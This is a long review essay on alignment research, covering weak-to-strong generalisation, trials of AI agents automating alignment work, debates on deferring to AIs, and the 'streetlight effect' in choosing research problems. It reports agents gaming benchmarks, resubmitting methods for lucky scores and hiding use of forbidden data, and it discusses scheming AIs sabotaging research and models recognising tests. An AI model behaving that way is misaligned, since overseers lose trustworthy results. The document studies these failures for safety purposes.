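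The most direct test of whether the results carry over is *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026). They used a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, on the difficult task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The team then gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Within five days, and for about $18,000, the agents found a method that recovered 97%.

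Wen and colleagues then tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks. The best method also worked for checking answers in mathematics and code. The second worked for mathematics but failed for code. It relied on the student's own guesses before training, and those guesses were much weaker for code.

Finally, they tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's full-scale training system. The method had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models, but on Sonnet 4 it improved the score by only half a point, which is within the range of chance. It corrects the supervisor's labels using the large model's existing preferences between answers, and here those preferences were too weak to help much. The researchers suspect they measured the preferences poorly, because they had asked the model to choose A or B without reasoning first.

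The agents also showed how easy it is to score well on a proxy task without solving it. In the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often right. In the coding task, they worked out how to group solutions by the model that had written them, then found which groups contained more correct ones. Neither trick shows how a weak supervisor can guide a strong model. Wen and colleagues had tried hard to remove such shortcuts beforehand, and kept these two tasks out of the agents' main search because of them. The problem will get worse as AI systems do more of the searching.

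Working directly on a large model can avoid some of these difficulties. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, also from 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had missed most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempted solutions, it closed 65% of the gap in safety scores, compared with 72% for the released model. Judging by these tests, a weaker AI can already do much of the work of aligning a stronger one. But people could still check the tests, and the Sonnet 4.5 episode raises the question of how much of the improvement would remain if the model didn't recognise them.

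### What evidence would show that a result carries over?

Nobody can test a method on a superhuman system before one exists, but researchers can test it on the next model. They would settle on a method using one generation, write down how they expect it to perform on the next, and then test it without further tuning. Burns and colleagues did something like this within a single project when they held out GPT-4 and about half of their language tasks while developing their methods. Successful forecasts across several generations would be much stronger evidence than a high score on one model.

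The forecast has to be specific enough that a result could prove it wrong. When steering barely changed Opus 4.5's behaviour, the model may have behaved well whether or not it recognised a test, or the steering may not have removed the recognition. Researchers could separate these explanations by training a known habit into a copy of the new model, as Hua and colleagues did with type hints, and checking whether steering still exposes it. They should also steer with vectors made from unrelated sentences, to check whether any strong push has the same effect.

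A result should also hold when another laboratory repeats the experiment. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned in unrelated ways. Their open models consistently learned to cheat, and some then became badly misaligned on certain tests, but not consistently. Smaller changes can matter too. In *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, a detector for whether a model recognises that it is being tested scored about 0.99 on familiar types of prompt and 0.81 on new ones, where guessing would score 0.5. The systems compared here existed at the same time and were far more alike than a current model and a superhuman one would be.

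It helps to know why a method works, even roughly. Wen and colleagues' second method needed a student whose first guesses were good, and it failed on code, where they weren't. The method they tried on Sonnet 4 needed clear preferences and failed when those were weak. Somebody who understood this could have predicted both failures by first measuring the quality of the guesses and the strength of the preferences. Gao hopes a full understanding will allow this kind of prediction on a larger scale, but a rough one would have been enough here.

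The most informative next test of weak-to-strong generalisation would remove the advantages that Burns and colleagues listed for their stand-in experiment. Researchers could first train the large model to predict its supervisor's mistakes very well, then see whether it still outperforms the supervisor. They could also choose tasks for which the training text contains no expert examples. If the large model recovered far less of the performance gap under either change, the original result would have depended on an advantage of the stand-in.

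None of these tests would settle what a system will do if it can recognise every test and has a reason to behave well only when tested. A method that can't expose a habit researchers planted probably won't expose a motive that a more capable system is trying to hide. But success with the planted habit is much weaker evidence that the method would expose such a motive, because the model with the planted habit wasn't trying to hide anything.

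## Does the full problem have to be solved by people, or at all?

Many researchers who work on simpler versions of alignment don't expect to solve the full problem themselves. Some think enough partial measures will make a catastrophe much less likely, so nobody may need a complete solution. Others think people only have to align an AI that is good enough at research to do the rest.

### Do partial measures add up?

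In December 2025, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, argued about the first idea in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Ngo complained that most of the field had stopped trying to solve alignment and was in effect writing persuasive memos for politicians. When Shah objected, Ngo distinguished three kinds of work. Some projects, such as alarming demonstrations and scenarios of the future, matter mainly because they persuade decision-makers. Others use engineering to make models more aligned. The third kind, which Ngo wants more of, is science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and if it succeeds, people will know in advance that it works.

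Shah replied that the vast majority of progress in the world is marginal. He pointed to methods such as AI control (safeguards that hold even if the model is misaligned) and monitoring a model's written reasoning. He thinks they could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody can be sure of that beforehand.

He also thinks the chance of success in a complicated situation follows an S-shaped curve, so many different things help when the chance is near the middle of the curve. As an invented example, suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 50%, and each useful measure multiplies the odds by 1.2. One measure raises the chance to about 55%, and ten raise it to 86%. If the chance starts at 1%, the same ten measures raise it only to about 6%. Shah had therefore assumed that anyone who dismissed engineering was very pessimistic, and was surprised to learn that Ngo puts the chance of doom below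 50%.

Ngo questions whether the measures help at all. If six of the ten help and four do equal harm, the chance rises only from 50% to 59%. Ngo considers agent foundations and interpretability almost the only parts of AI safety that are robustly good. He can't tell whether RLHF, evaluations and nearly all governance work have a good, bad or neutral effect, and he thinks engineering reduces risk only if people get lucky. Shah accepts that any group in the field, including the scientists, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse. They still disagree about engineering as a whole, which Shah expects to reduce the risk substantially.

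Ngo offers little evidence that fundamental science is the safer choice. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity about deep truths had also driven most of the progress in AI. Ngo answered that deep learning took off when AI researchers put off trying to understand cognition and pursued measurable scores instead, but admitted that such explanations are easy to construct afterwards. Shah's case also has a gap, because the odds multiply only if the measures work independently, and an AI capable enough to get past one safeguard may get past several others for the same reason.

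### An AI that is good enough to help

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith argues for getting help from AI. He borrows Jan Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for an AI that safely performs every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. An aligned superintelligence could do that too, so an alignment MVP can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, and it may be much easier. Carlsmith used to ask how hard it would be for people to align a superintelligence by themselves, but he now considers that the wrong question.

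People would still have a role after building an alignment MVP, because its safety might depend on their checking its work. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for a later stage, when people no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the research.

Carlsmith thinks safe automation depends on three conditions. First, people have to be able to evaluate the research. Second, they have to deal with scheming, where an AI covertly works to gain power and might sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. Scheming AIs may not arise by default at this level of capability, and if they do, people may be able to detect and prevent the scheming. Another option is to get good research out of AIs that are still scheming, which Carlsmith finds frightening and would accept only as a temporary measure. Third, the project needs enough time, data, computing power and staff. Even an excellent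 automated researcher could run out of time if other AIs are improving capabilities just as fast, so he still wants developers to be able to slow down.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers the later stage, when AIs do virtually all the work of aligning their successors and people couldn't stop them if they turned out to be badly misaligned. It proposes handing over to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, since weaker AIs are less likely to scheme. Redwood Research hopes that AIs that start out aligned and wise enough will make the next generation more so, and calls this the "Basin of Good Deference". It tentatively gives these AIs a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead over outside threats, but only if the first ones are good enough. It is unsure exactly how the basin works or how hard it is to reach.

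### Research that people can judge only by thinking about it

The condition about evaluation is harder to meet for some kinds of research than others. Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. In some fields, they can watch a number go up, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. In what he calls normal science, they can run experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue, and they often keep disagreeing. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough but doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could test its predictions.

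A lot of alignment research is experimental, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating it. But some is conceptual, including the diamond vault report and most arguments that a particular system is safe to release. People already disagree about which human work of this kind is good. With a human colleague, they at least have what Carlsmith calls process-focused evidence, such as good reason to believe the colleague is honestly trying, which they may not have with an AI.

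He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve methods of checking the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. They could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them.

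*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that automation could fail even if no AI is scheming. The paper focuses on the final product of the research, an estimate of the probability that the next AI is scheming. People can't safely put a dangerous AI in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to judge what indirect tests imply and then combine many such judgements.

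Combining the results of several papers can lead to a badly wrong conclusion even when each paper is sound. Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model is scheming. It then gets ten papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 1,000, but if all ten rest on the same assumption and amount to a single piece of evidence, it falls only to 1 in 3. Papers written by copies of one AI are especially likely to share assumptions.

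Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI mistakes to be harder to spot than human ones. Training an AI to produce research that people approve of doesn't remove the mistakes that people miss. An AI may also make mistakes that wouldn't occur to a person, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model being tested can see it. In most sciences, later work eventually exposes errors, but in alignment research, a company that trusts an overconfident estimate might release a dangerous model before that happens.

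Leike is more optimistic in *Alignment is not solved*. He says the job is to build a model that is as good at alignment research as people are, and that they trust to do it more than they trust themselves. He expects them to be able to follow its work because it is in their own field. He concedes that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria. If AIs turn out to have poor research judgement, he suggests letting them try many ideas, keeping the interesting results and repeating those many times.

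Repetition would weed out results that were due to chance, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that every copy of the model makes. A reader of Leike's post raised this problem and added that small decisions require judgement too. An AI that writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, and nobody can double-check all of those choices.

### Can people hand on a problem they don't understand?

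John Wentworth objected to this kind of plan three years before Carlsmith's essay, in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (Wentworth, 2022). He says that researchers most often avoid the hard parts of alignment by proposing to leave them to a future AI, which they would align without understanding those parts. He admits that this isn't the most charitable summary.

The plan looks circular. If people need to understand alignment deeply before they can trust an AI to research it, the AI can't be the source of that understanding. Carlsmith replies that people wouldn't necessarily have to do much physics to build an AI that automates physics. He thinks an alignment MVP mainly requires much more of the experimental work researchers already do, though he accepts that it might also require serious conceptual advances.

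This reply shows that the plan isn't circular in principle, but it doesn't fully answer Wentworth. People could test a physics AI's predictions even if they found its theories baffling. If an alignment AI proposed a way to prevent Soares's sharp left turn, experiments on weaker systems might not show whether it was right. People would need some understanding of the hard part to recognise a solution, though they might need much less than they would to find one. When Wen and colleagues tested automated research on weak-to-strong generalisation, they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them, but they also had a reliable score to judge the ideas by.

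Carlsmith says that if people can't build an alignment MVP, or if one wouldn't be enough, they could decide never to build superintelligence. They could also pause long enough to enhance human researchers or emulate human brains on computers. Automated research might still be useful, because it could produce evidence of danger that persuades people to stop.

### Ten failures that researchers already know how to measure

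In the largest trial so far, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) deliberately avoided research that is hard to check. They gave AI agents ten faults to fix in small open models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing them and sharing the results. Each method got about half an hour of training on one processor.

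The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score a method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* shares together and takes the *n*th root. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is 43%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, as measured by three standard tests.

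According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading methods also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They reduced bad behaviour in almost every comparison when another AI tried to provoke it over a multi-turn conversation. The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

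Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. On all seven faults for which people submitted ideas, the agents found a method that beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic highlights the result for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and six people's proposals closed an average of 20%. But Anthropic also says that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The people had no chance to test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison between people and agents.

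The trial gives more evidence on whether agents need people to tell them where to start. Thirty runs began with a human researcher's idea, and in another thirty the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas didn't improve the results. In the earlier trial by Wen and colleagues, giving each agent a different rough direction had helped a lot, because agents without one soon converged on a few similar ideas. The two trials used different tasks and different versions of Claude, so it isn't clear which result is more typical. In the later trial, the agents mostly refined published techniques. For the fault of giving in to users' beliefs, 98% of their methods were versions of a single technique.

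Some agents cheated in both trials. In the earlier one, agents worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether their score rose. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of the ways their agents would cheat. In the later trial, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed 1,601 records of the agents' work and found cheating in 2.4% of them. Some agents had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance, and others had hidden their use of forbidden data. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the review caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. But the reviewer was the same model as the agents, so it may share their blind spots, as Bowkis and colleagues would expect.

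These results are good evidence that AI can already take over a substantial part of alignment research, the part where people have described a fault and built several tests for it. Anthropic notes that some faults may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that nobody has checked whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

### Solving questions and stating them

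AI has now solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In November 2026, for example, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859. The hypothesis is that a particular function, closely connected to the prime numbers, equals zero only at certain known points and at points on a single line. Mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than 150 years, but throughout that time they agreed on what it meant and on what would count as a proof.

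This weakens one reason to doubt that AI can help with alignment, the suspicion that it can't do research as well as the best people. It is much weaker evidence that people can trust AI with conceptual research. Carlsmith groups mathematics with normal science because people have strong ways of checking it, and Bowkis and colleagues use proofs as an example of a task with clear criteria.

It should also change how researchers treat the parts of alignment that have exact statements, such as the 2015 requirements for a shutdown button and the Alignment Research Center's challenge to predict the accuracy of a 432-parameter network. If AI can settle questions like these quickly, more of the difficulty will lie in choosing them. An AI might prove that a design meets every shutdown requirement, but people would still have to decide whether those were the right requirements.

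Wen and colleagues say this is already happening, with the main bottleneck in alignment research moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without exploiting their flaws. Wentworth made a similar point in 2022, that most of the value and difficulty of a project lie in finding the right precise version of a vague idea. He gives the example of his own work on abstraction, which began with some examples and a rough intuition that an abstraction throws away detail but keeps whatever is relevant far away. Most of the work was finding a definition that fitted the examples and allowed him to prove things.

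Leike gives reasons to think the bottleneck is less serious. Several areas of alignment already have usable measures, and he thinks researchers could probably create more by writing down criteria, letting agents optimise for them, and revising the criteria when agents find loopholes. He also says decisions based on research taste take a very small fraction of his team's time, so automating everything else would still help enormously. But a quick decision can still determine whether months of work are useful. In the trial by Chen and colleagues, the agents did well without human ideas about methods, but people had chosen the ten faults and the benchmarks.

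AI may eventually take over stating questions too. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to start inventing their own measures of alignment, and warn that a flaw in one would spread to all the research that relied on it. They suggest testing agents on finished research projects that are too recent to be in the agents' training data. The agents would get the notes and code from partway through a project and try to continue it, and researchers would compare the results with what the original team did. If the notes stopped when the team had a vague worry but no precise question, the test would show whether an agent could find a good one.

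## What draws researchers toward easier questions?

If AI does more of the work of answering questions, people's choice of questions will matter more, and importance isn't the only thing that guides that choice. One way it can go wrong is the streetlight effect, in which researchers search where it is easy to look instead of where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from an old joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

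John Wentworth thinks most of the alignment field works on easy problems that don't matter. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), he tries to explain how so many people could end up doing this. He had hoped the field would settle on a shared approach and then progress much faster, but he writes that this hope is "basically dead". He doesn't try to prove that most current research is beside the point, and refers readers who doubt it to other essays, including Soares's critique of particular plans.

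### Who stays in the field

Wentworth imagines two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on alignment. Alice works on the diamond vault problem and Bob works on debate. By the end, Alice understands much better why her problem is hard. She correctly sees that she has made no progress on it, and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob has some small results to show, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him.

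Nobody has to be foolish for this to happen. The funders can easily see that Bob is getting results, but they can hardly measure whether those results make a catastrophe less likely. If Alice had stayed, she might have burned out, or her funders might have noticed that she had produced nothing.

Differences in how many people stay with each problem add up quickly. Suppose 100 newcomers divide evenly between a hard problem and an easy one, and each year 80% of those on the easy problem continue, but only 20% of those on the hard one do. After two years, 32 people remain on the easy problem and 2 on the hard one. The hard problem's share has fallen from half to about 6%, although nobody has decided that it matters less.

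This calculation doesn't include how much either problem matters, so the result would be the same even if the hard problem were worthless. Wentworth concedes this. Selection favours easy problems whether or not they are the right ones, so a topic's popularity is poor evidence of whether it is important.

Selection can also act on theories. In another of Wentworth's examples, Sam, the head of an AI company, wants to win the race to build very capable AI and consults two thinkers, Eliezer and Paul, about a safety strategy. Eliezer's theory rules out racing, while Paul's can barely be read as allowing it. Sam adopts Paul's theory, and the version that spreads through the company is even more favorable to racing than the original. Wentworth gives no evidence about how any real company chose its strategy. But if something like this happens, a company's safety researchers can be completely sincere,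 because the selection happened before they arrived.

### Turning away from the hard part

Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything, because newcomers often drift toward easy problems before anyone has funded or dropped them. His example is Carol, who also starts on the vault problem. She notices that an AI that tampers with its sensors can make a fault undetectable, so people can't correct it. She briefly wonders whether a solution could avoid relying on accurate sensors. Wentworth considers this the first time she has thought about the real problem. Within seconds she finds she has nowhere to begin and goes back to something easier.

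On this account, Carol finds her reasons after she flinches. She may add a simplifying assumption and insist that the problem is impossible without it. She may say that solving an easier version is still useful progress, or that near-term AIs will be able to solve the rest. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

Turner, Shah and Carlsmith have each made serious arguments for one of those reasons, so Carol's could be a good one even if she adopted it to escape discomfort. Wentworth says that someone who is flinching will always find another rationalisation. That makes the theory hard to test, because a researcher with a sound case for changing direction would also have an answer to each objection.

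He does mention one piece of evidence, a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You on their first attempt. Apparently they very reliably did what Carol does, introducing an assumption and declaring the level impossible without it. The workshop leader could tell they were wrong because the levels have known solutions. But nobody can look up the answer when an alignment researcher says that a problem is impossible without some assumption.

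The rest of the evidence is anecdotal and conflicting. One commenter doubted that the flinch happens, since researchers gain respect by pointing out new difficulties. Another replied that five years earlier people had said openly that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat and have friends. Someone who had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over two years thought the vast majority were doing comfortable work, while the first commenter thought about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good for the big problem. The commenters may disagree because they know different people.

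The doubter also asked why, if Wentworth is right, he can't convince good researchers that their projects are doomed. The reply was that many of them readily admit their work won't solve alignment. They protect the belief that it is still valuable, perhaps as one part of a larger solution. But it is hard to design a part for a solution nobody has described, and according to the reply, researchers who claim their work is such a part usually haven't tried to show that it would fit.

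Even a real blank wall may be less discouraging than Wentworth suggests. One commenter, who teaches people how to think, sometimes brings them to such a wall on purpose. The commenter said they tend to go quiet, and that the actual thinking seems to happen then.

### When the lamp is the right place to look

Another commenter had always sympathised with the drunk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the keys are under the lamp, where he would certainly find them, and a 90% chance that they are in the park, where he would have only a 5% chance of finding them in the dark. Searching under the lamp succeeds 10% of the time and searching the park 4.5% of the time, so he should start with the lamp. In the joke, however, he knows the keys are in the park, so searching under the lamp is useless. It is also useless once he has searched all the lit pavement and found nothing, and he should then search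 the park or look for a torch.

Thomas Kwa made the general version of this argument in a long reply to Wentworth, and still largely stood by it a year later. Kwa thinks that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems where effort is likely to bring progress, and that this preference does harm only when people can't also judge which problems are relevant. Kwa sees simplifying a problem and solving an easier version as basic techniques rather than excuses, as long as somebody eventually solves the hard version.

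Kwa also points out that theorists disagree about what the core problems are, so most people must be wrong about them. Someone who refuses to give up may spend years on an irrelevant problem or a hopeless approach. Kwa guesses that this has done as much harm as streetlighting. Kwa's example is decision theory, which may once have taken about 30% of researchers' time, though Kwa wasn't sure of the figure.

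As Kwa understands it, MIRI concentrated on decision theory partly because that was the problem it could best hire people for. This fits Soares's account, in which MIRI chose its topics partly by asking what it could already study mathematically. If so, even a very hard problem can become popular because the people and methods to study it are available.

Many supposed core problems are also hard to start work on because they are described only as a lack of something, such as any idea of what is going on inside a neural network. Kwa contrasts these with unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model, which researchers can attempt and tell whether they have succeeded. Kwa would measure progress by methods that solve such well-defined problems and would also be useful in a plan for much more capable AI.

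In the comments, a defender of Wentworth's position proposed a test similar to the second half of that one, asking whether a piece of work would still be relevant once people had solved the rest of the problem. Two people who accept both tests can disagree about a project without discussing anyone's motives.

Besides attracting money, results can show researchers where they are wrong. One researcher who objected to much mainstream work still valued testing ideas on real models, because it is easy to fool yourself with a beautiful theory. Bob can at least learn from his experiments if he is wrong about debate in small models, though he may learn little about whether debate would work with a much more capable AI.

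Leo Gao objected that Wentworth's standard is too high, since most work in many fields is poor, often predictably and partly because of bad incentives, and a few people do good work anyway. A commenter replied that in alignment the poor work is also what spreads most successfully. But the same had been true of AI research. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model that in retrospect was a major step. A paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size, data and computing power, went almost unnoticed when it came out.

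A field can therefore reward the wrong work for years and still succeed, if a few people keep doing the right work and there is enough time. Some critics object to streetlighting mainly because it is slow. One of the harshest critics in the discussion believed alignment researchers would eventually solve the real problems by searching under one streetlight after another, but that it would take far too long. Another thought interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

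Neglect is another reason to want more people working on theory, even for someone who values the engineering and doesn't think researchers chose it to avoid harder questions. If hundreds of people are already doing experiments and only a few are working on foundations, the next researcher may do more good on foundations.

One reviewer of the post called it "armchair psychologizing" about why opponents fail to agree. Explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that the belief is false, and it is easy to explain the other side's beliefs the same way. Kwa reads most of the post as a complaint that the average researcher doesn't share Wentworth's taste for physics-style approaches, and a critic could add that theorists prefer problems where no experiment can prove them wrong. Wentworth openly assumes that most alignment research is useless, and he apologises to the researchers he describes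 for being unfair to them. His mechanisms would explain widespread streetlighting, but establishing that it is widespread still requires examining the research.

### Genes and a laboratory experiment

Evidence from other sciences doesn't depend on opinions of alignment researchers. Stoeger and colleagues (2018) investigated why biologists study some genes and ignore others. Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the streetlight effect in an experiment and found that data about one good option reduced exploration.

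An invented example shows how this can happen even when everyone is sensible. Ten people each choose one of three options. They know that the first is worth 60 points and that each of the others is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, an average of 50. Anyone who cares only about their own next choice takes the 60. If all ten do so, they never learn what the other two are worth, although there is a 75% chance that at least one is worth 100. The group would do better in the long run if two people tried the unknown options and told the rest. If the known option were worth only 20, people would try the others without encouragement.

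Research of this kind can show that streetlighting doesn't require timid or poorly trained people, which makes Wentworth's selection mechanism more plausible and the flinch less necessary as an explanation, but it can't identify which neglected alignment problems are valuable. Biologists can eventually find out whether a gene they ignored plays a part in a disease, but alignment researchers have no comparable way to check whether a topic everyone abandoned was valuable. They may not even have reliable data about one good option, since Bob knows how fast he is progressing on debate but not how much that progress is worth.

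### Problems that company leaders can see

Wentworth complains that work on easy problems is wasted. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), Wei Dai argues that some of it could do harm. A problem is legible if outsiders such as funders and company leaders can readily see that it exists and matters, as when a chatbot helps people make biological weapons. Dai expects leaders to hold back an AI while a problem like this is obviously unsolved, but to release it when the only problems left are ones they can't see or understand.

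Suppose a company won't release a powerful system until it has solved a legible problem, which will take four years. Other researchers will solve an equally dangerous illegible problem in three years, a year before the release. If extra people help solve the legible problem in two years, the company will release the system a year before the illegible problem is solved. Dai concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because the company will then wait for that one too.

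Dai's examples in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) include people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the possibility that AIs need to be good at philosophy before people can rely on them for safety research. Dai expects problems that leaders can't see to be less visible to researchers and funders too. If so, the selection that keeps Bob in the field also draws people toward the problems whose solution would lead to an earlier release.

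The argument assumes that leaders wait, and many readers doubted that they do. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Dai answered that the argument then applies to whichever problems are likely to delay a release. The logic still holds under that reply, but it may apply to few cases. If the company in the example were going to release its system after two years regardless, the extra researchers would have removed one of two dangers and nobody would have lost any time.

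It also assumes that solving the legible problem doesn't help with the illegible one. Dai attributes the opposite view to Christiano, that work on a legible problem, such as aligning current models with RLHF, may build knowledge and skills that people need for a less legible one, such as aligning much more capable models. If so, the extra work in the example might shorten the three years as well as the four. Dai would still ask whether there are even less legible problems that are safer and more valuable to work on.

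One commenter had almost the reverse worry, that people often solve legible problems in ways that make illegible ones worse. The commenter's central example was RLHF, which can reward faults that raters miss. This objection doesn't depend on what company leaders do.

Another assumption is that somebody has to solve the illegible problems before release. A commenter suggested that most philosophical questions could wait if the AI accepted correction, though people would then have to agree on who gets to correct it. Dai also compares problems that are equally tractable, but a problem often becomes easier to work on around when it becomes legible, because researchers can then reproduce it in a test model and experiment. The best time to work on it may therefore be when Dai would have people move on to something more obscure.

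### Paying people who have nothing to show yet

Wentworth would address the streetlight effect by recruiting different people. He thinks the core problems require roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, mainly because someone who knows a lot of applied mathematics is more likely to recognise an analogy and borrow a tool. He would like these recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, which he thinks recruits too many ordinary science undergraduates through university clubs.

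MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, replied that only about 20% of its participants over roughly four rounds had been undergraduates. Kwa added that many people with physics doctorates already work on alignment and that, by Wentworth's standards, most of them are presumably still streetlighting. Selection would affect a physicist much as it affects Alice, unless the physicist makes progress quickly.

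Kwa would rather change the incentives, for example by paying researchers more when outsiders can't readily appreciate their results, and by rewarding plans that at least try to work for superintelligence. But it is hard for a funder to tell whether a researcher who is stuck is working on something important. A commenter noted that Einstein took about ten years to get from a first inkling to a finished theory. Another agreed that such patience matters but had no idea how to decide whom to fund in the meantime.

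Several commenters recommended publishing failed attempts, which would be an easier place to start. When Alice leaves, the next newcomer has to work out again why the vault problem is hard. If she wrote up what she had learned, she would have something to show a funder, and other people could see which approaches had already failed. The vault report is largely a record of failed attempts.

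## Does the way a problem is stated change the solutions people find?

Seeing somebody else's attempt at a problem can narrow the solutions people think of, although records of failed attempts also save newcomers from repeating them. In 1991 the engineer David Jansson and the psychologist Steven Smith asked design students for ideas for a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable coffee cup that wouldn't spill. Some students got only the written task, while others also got a drawing of an existing design with deliberate flaws, some of which contradicted the task. Students who saw a drawing tended to repeat its features, including the flaws, even when they were told to avoid particular ones.

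According to *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, the result held for four design problems and for experienced designers. But when Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013) gave three of the same problems to 12 teams of master's students in *Overcoming Design Fixation Through Education and Creativity Methods*, the teams that had first learned about the effect copied fewer features. With so few teams, one or two unusual ones could account for much of the difference. Cherickal Viswanathan found that physical models can also reduce the copying of flaws, depending on the designer's experience.

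Unlike a flawed drawing, the vault report explains what went wrong with each attempt, so readers should be less likely to copy those attempts. But they may still adopt what the attempts have in common, such as the idea of training a reporter on answers from people.

### A familiar method that hides a shorter one

People can also get stuck on a method of their own. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published a series of experiments with imaginary water jars. If three jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, for example, you can measure out 100 by filling the largest jar, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). Luchins gave people several problems in a row that all needed this method.

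The next problem had jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The long method still works, because 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but it is much easier to fill the first jar and pour off 3. One group of college freshmen used the long method in 77% of their answers to the first two problems like this. They then got jars of 28, 76 and 3 units with a target of 25. The long method gives 42 here, so they had to find the short one. Even after that, they used the long method in more than 60% of their answers to the next two problems.

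A warning helped people find a short solution. More than half found one after Luchins told them "Don't be blind," according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). Changing the setting may help as well. In the experiments in *Einstellung defused*, people who used real jars at a sink were less attached to the long method than people who had no jars to handle.

More practice with a method strengthens the habit of using it. Crooks and McNeil gave people 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 problems that needed the long method. Flexibility on later problems fell steadily as the number of practice problems rose, although Luchins had thought the amount of practice made no difference.

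The jar experiments vary what people have solved beforehand and keep the wording of the problems the same, so they bear most directly on the plan of starting with simpler versions. Pólya recommended easier problems because they teach a method, and the long method works well on the problems it suits. But someone who has spent a year explaining tiny networks case by case may keep looking for cases to check in a network that needs a different approach.

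### Two descriptions of one disease

In other experiments, people get the same facts in different words. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. A second group of 155 read that 400 people would die under A, while B had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose A, although saving 200 of the 600 means that 400 die.

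Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by how differently people treat gains and losses. People tend to prefer a certain gain to a gamble, but will gamble to avoid a certain loss.

The result has replicated well. The Many Labs project tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples and published the findings in 2014 as *Investigating Variation in Replicability*. The disease problem was one of ten effects that replicated consistently, though the effect was distinctly smaller than in 1981. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in a replication database, lists a 2021 study in which the effect appeared whether the disease was real or invented.

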